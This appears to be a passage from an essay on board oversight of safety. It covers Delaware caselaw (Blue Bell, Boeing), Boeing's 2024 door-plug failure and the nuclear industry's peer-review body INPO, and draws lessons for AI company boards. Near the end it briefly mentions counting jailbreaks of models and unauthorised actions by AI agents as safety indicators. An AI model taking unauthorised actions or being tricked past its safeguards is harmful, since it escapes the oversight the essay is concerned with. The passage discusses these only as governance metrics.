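Plaintiffs rarely win these cases because they have to prove bad faith, and poor judgment or even serious carelessness isn't enough. They could show, for example, that directors "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" (quoted in Goodwin, 2019). Directors who lose may have to pay damages themselves. Many charters excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but Delaware law doesn't let a charter excuse disloyalty, which includes a bad-faith failure of oversight.

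A case involving Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, gave the duty more force. In early 2015 the company had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. It recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, as Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* recounts. A stockholder alleged that managers had known of contamination problems for years and that the board had no committee, schedule or reporting procedure for food safety. The directors answered that the company was subject to food safety rules and inspections, and that managers regularly discussed operations with them.

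A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it in June 2019, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) held that directors must at least try to create a board-level system for monitoring risks central to the business, as food safety clearly was for a company that made only ice cream. Ordinary conversations with managers about operations did not count as such a system.

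Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to aircraft in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). She allowed stockholders to pursue claims that the board had no system for monitoring safety before the Lion Air crash and that it then ignored the warning the crash provided. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports that, on the facts alleged, most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, some of whom knew far more about the plane than the directors did. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, stress that even independent directors may be personally liable for failing to oversee the company's core risks.

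At that stage Zurn had to assume that the stockholders' allegations were true. The parties settled before a trial, so no court decided whether the directors had breached their duty. The $237.5 million settlement, which JD Supra called "staggering", was less than one day of Boeing's revenue in 2018. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, since the stockholders had sued on the company's behalf. The governance changes probably mattered more. Boeing agreed to keep at least three directors with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety, to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work.

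### What the duty could require of an AI board

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors owe the same duty. A company whose main product is an advanced AI model would struggle to argue that the model's safety is a side issue. A careful board would have a safety committee, receive the results of dangerous-capability tests on a fixed schedule, and record its discussions. It would also make sure serious staff complaints reached directors without managers filtering them.

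Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company, so OpenAI Group's directors would be unwise to assume that its work fulfils their own duty, and they need to see its findings themselves. Google DeepMind reviews its models internally, which raises the similar question of how much of those reviews reaches Alphabet's directors.

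The duty requires directors to monitor the company but places few limits on what they decide. Suppose a test shows that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. If the directors never hear of it because they never asked for such reports, stockholders would have a plausible claim after a disaster. If the directors read the report, discuss it for an hour and release the model anyway for the revenue, the claim would probably fail unless they knew that they were breaking the law.

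Courts have also been more willing to enforce the duty when a company breaks the law than when it takes a bad business risk. Blue Bell and Boeing were in heavily regulated industries. AI companies face fewer rules, although California, New York and the European Union have begun to regulate them through disclosure laws. A board that let managers disregard the company's own published safety plan might be in a position closer to that of Blue Bell's board.

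The oversight duty is in one respect easier to enforce than the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. The 2% or $2 million threshold applies to suits over balancing, so it shouldn't stop a small stockholder from suing over oversight. But stockholders have to prove their case largely from company records, and since 2025 Delaware has mostly limited their inspection rights to formal board materials such as minutes. Before that change, the Boeing plaintiffs obtained tens of thousands of internal documents. As with the balancing duty, people harmed by a model get nothing from these suits, because any damages go to the company.

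### Boeing after its reforms

A supporter of ordinary governance could say that Boeing hardly applied it to safety before 2019, when the board created an aerospace safety committee. On this view, the period since then is a fairer test of ordinary governance.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair damaged rivets and refitted it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the work. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

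AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024) notes that a panel of outside experts was already examining the company when this happened. Congress had ordered the review in 2020. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety, and that employees who check planes on the FAA's behalf doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. Constant changes to training and procedures also confused employees. The Senate Commerce Committee highlighted the panel's finding that people at Boeing did not thoroughly understand its safety management system, the formal routine for finding and addressing hazards.

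The panel's report to the FAA contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. FLYING's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* reports that one recommendation was to investigate safety concerns through a process "sufficiently autonomous to ensure confidence in nonretaliatory measures". Boeing had already promised its stockholders an ombudsperson, which suggests that creating a complaint channel is much easier than getting people to trust it.

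The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) states that the agency agreed in September 2024 with all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing. The FAA had capped 737 MAX production at 38 planes a month after the door-plug failure. In autumn 2025 it let Boeing resume some of its own final safety certification and raise production to 42 planes a month. These looser restrictions are some evidence that the FAA thought Boeing's factories had improved, but they don't establish whether an inspector who finds a missing bolt now feels safe reporting it.

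The door-plug failure is evidence against the idea that good committees and written procedures are enough, since Boeing had both by 2024. It doesn't prove that the new board committee was useless, because directors can't inspect bolts and a culture that formed over decades may need more than five years to change. A mission guardian, such as a trust above Boeing's board, would have had the same difficulty because it would have received its information from the same managers.

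### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its own members. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), remains responsible for enforcing the law. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

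INPO's 22 members include every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Its budget is about $110 million, or roughly $5 million per member, and comes mostly from dues. About 375 people work there, some on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 more for short assignments in 2025. A maintenance manager from one plant may therefore spend a week examining another company's maintenance, and will know from experience where people cut corners.

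Inspectors visit each plant about every two years, alternating between a full peer review, traditionally by 18 to 25 experts, and a smaller check whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, compare the plant with the industry's best practices, and give it an overall score from 1 to 5. They report the results to the utility's chief executive in person. The standards often go beyond federal rules, so a plant can comply with the law and still do badly.

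Between visits, INPO staff monitor each plant's data for signs of decline. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) explains that a station with three reactors can compare them with each other, while head office can compare its plants with the rest of the industry. INPO gives more attention to a plant whose performance declines and, in severe cases, assigns it a recovery team that observes its work directly.

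INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant. In an older edition of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, it claims authority "to bring pressure for change on individual members", and most of that pressure passes between chief executives. If a utility won't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. INPO can eventually suspend the company's membership. It has apparently never done so, since every licensed operator has kept its membership continuously.

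In INPO's early years, its president showed the chief executives at its annual conferences each company's scores by name. A chief executive could explain away a poor score to his own board, but he would have struggled to do so with peers who ran the same kind of plant. Those peers had good reason to care about his score, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and Congress against all of them.

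The pressure didn't always work on its own. The NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In early 1988 it told the utility's directors that top management was at fault, and the chief executive and president soon left. By then the utility was losing money every day the plant stood idle and needed the NRC's permission to restart it, which made INPO's criticism much harder to ignore.

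### Insurance and shared liability

INPO also has influence through insurance. Members that belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, have authorised INPO to share its evaluation reports with the insurer. The results affect what members pay for insurance, so a poor evaluation can cost a company money even if nothing goes wrong.

Operators are liable for each other's accidents too. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident's damage to the public exceeds the plant's insurance, every operator has to contribute. In 2024 the maximum was about $166 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The blogger Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that INPO's power over operators comes from this shared liability. He adds that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant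 outside INPO, which would make membership voluntary only in theory.

Devanney's explanation is plausible, but operators already shared this liability before Three Mile Island and had not set up anything like INPO. It seems the accident prompted them to act on the risk.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

The nuclear industry's figures improved greatly. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) reported that unplanned automatic shutdowns, or scrams, had fallen by almost 90% since 1980. The median capability factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant is able to produce, was a record 82.6% in 1995 and is now above 93%. The typical plant therefore went from losing about 64 days' worth of output a year to losing fewer than 26. INPO also says that radiation doses to workers and industrial accidents are near record lows.

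These figures come from the industry, and INPO keeps its scores for individual plants confidential. It argues that staff would be less candid if outsiders could read the reports. That is probably true, but confidentiality also means the public can't check whether low scores predict trouble or lead to improvements.

Separating INPO's effect from the regulator's is even harder. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. Every operator joined INPO, so no American plant had the new regulations without INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group NEI, credits the utilities' own culture, the NRC and INPO without separating their effects. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found another cause of better operation: plants produced more after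 states deregulated electricity markets and a few companies bought up many reactors.

A plant can also increase its output without becoming safer. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The owner had put off an inspection to keep the plant running, and the NRC had agreed to part of the delay. INPO's visits hadn't caught the corrosion, and the following year INPO started a new programme of reviews for such leaks.

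Scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO admits that halving the number of significant events from the 2021 level is "proving to be challenging". Still, the long-term improvement is too large to dismiss, and INPO probably deserves some of the credit because it addressed management problems that a regulator checking compliance with specific rules would have struggled to reach.

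### What AI companies have of this

Nuclear operators work under a regulator that can close a plant, and Peach Bottom suggests that INPO needed such a regulator behind it. Boeing also had a regulator, but the FAA delegated much of its checking to Boeing's own employees. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A regulator isn't enough if it depends on the company for its facts. AI companies must publish some of their safety plans, and OpenAI must keep promises it made to two attorneys general, but American developers don't need a licence from a safety agency to train or sell a model.

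Scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns, are a useful safety indicator because they are frequent, easy to count and usually harmless. Managers can notice a bad trend and correct it years before an accident. AI companies should count events such as successful attempts to trick a model or unauthorised actions by AI agents. But nobody knows how well these counts predict a catastrophe, and Anthropic says its tests for dangerous abilities are often inconclusive. An AI company's board can therefore follow good procedures and still lack a reliable measure of whether risk is increasing.

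Profit and safety also coincide more often at a nuclear plant than at an AI lab. A scram, or emergency reactor shutdown, stops the plant from selling electricity, so preventing one improves both safety and revenue. A lab that delays a model for safety reasons gets no similar financial benefit.

AI companies have no such shared liability. If one company's model causes a disaster, its rivals don't have to pay for the damage, and they may gain its customers. Their common interest in safety is weaker, and is mainly a fear that one accident would bring strict laws for everyone. Nuclear utilities also had less reason to keep secrets from each other in 1979, because most of them sold power in separate territories. INPO says its members still share safety information even where they now compete, but unlike AI companies, they aren't racing to build a better product every few months. An insurer that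 covered all the leading AI developers, and charged more after a bad inspection, would give them some of the motive that nuclear utilities have.

Of these supports, AI companies could most easily copy staff authority to stop work. The NRC licenses reactor operators individually, and they have the authority to shut down the reactor themselves when they think it is unsafe. Pierson could only ask his superiors to stop Boeing's production line. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published procedures are closer to Boeing's, since the chief executive or a senior officer makes the main decisions and other employees can advise, report a concern or resign. Either company could let a few qualified safety testers halt a training run on their own judgment, without a new law or a change of ownership. Its managers would have to accept some unnecessary halts.
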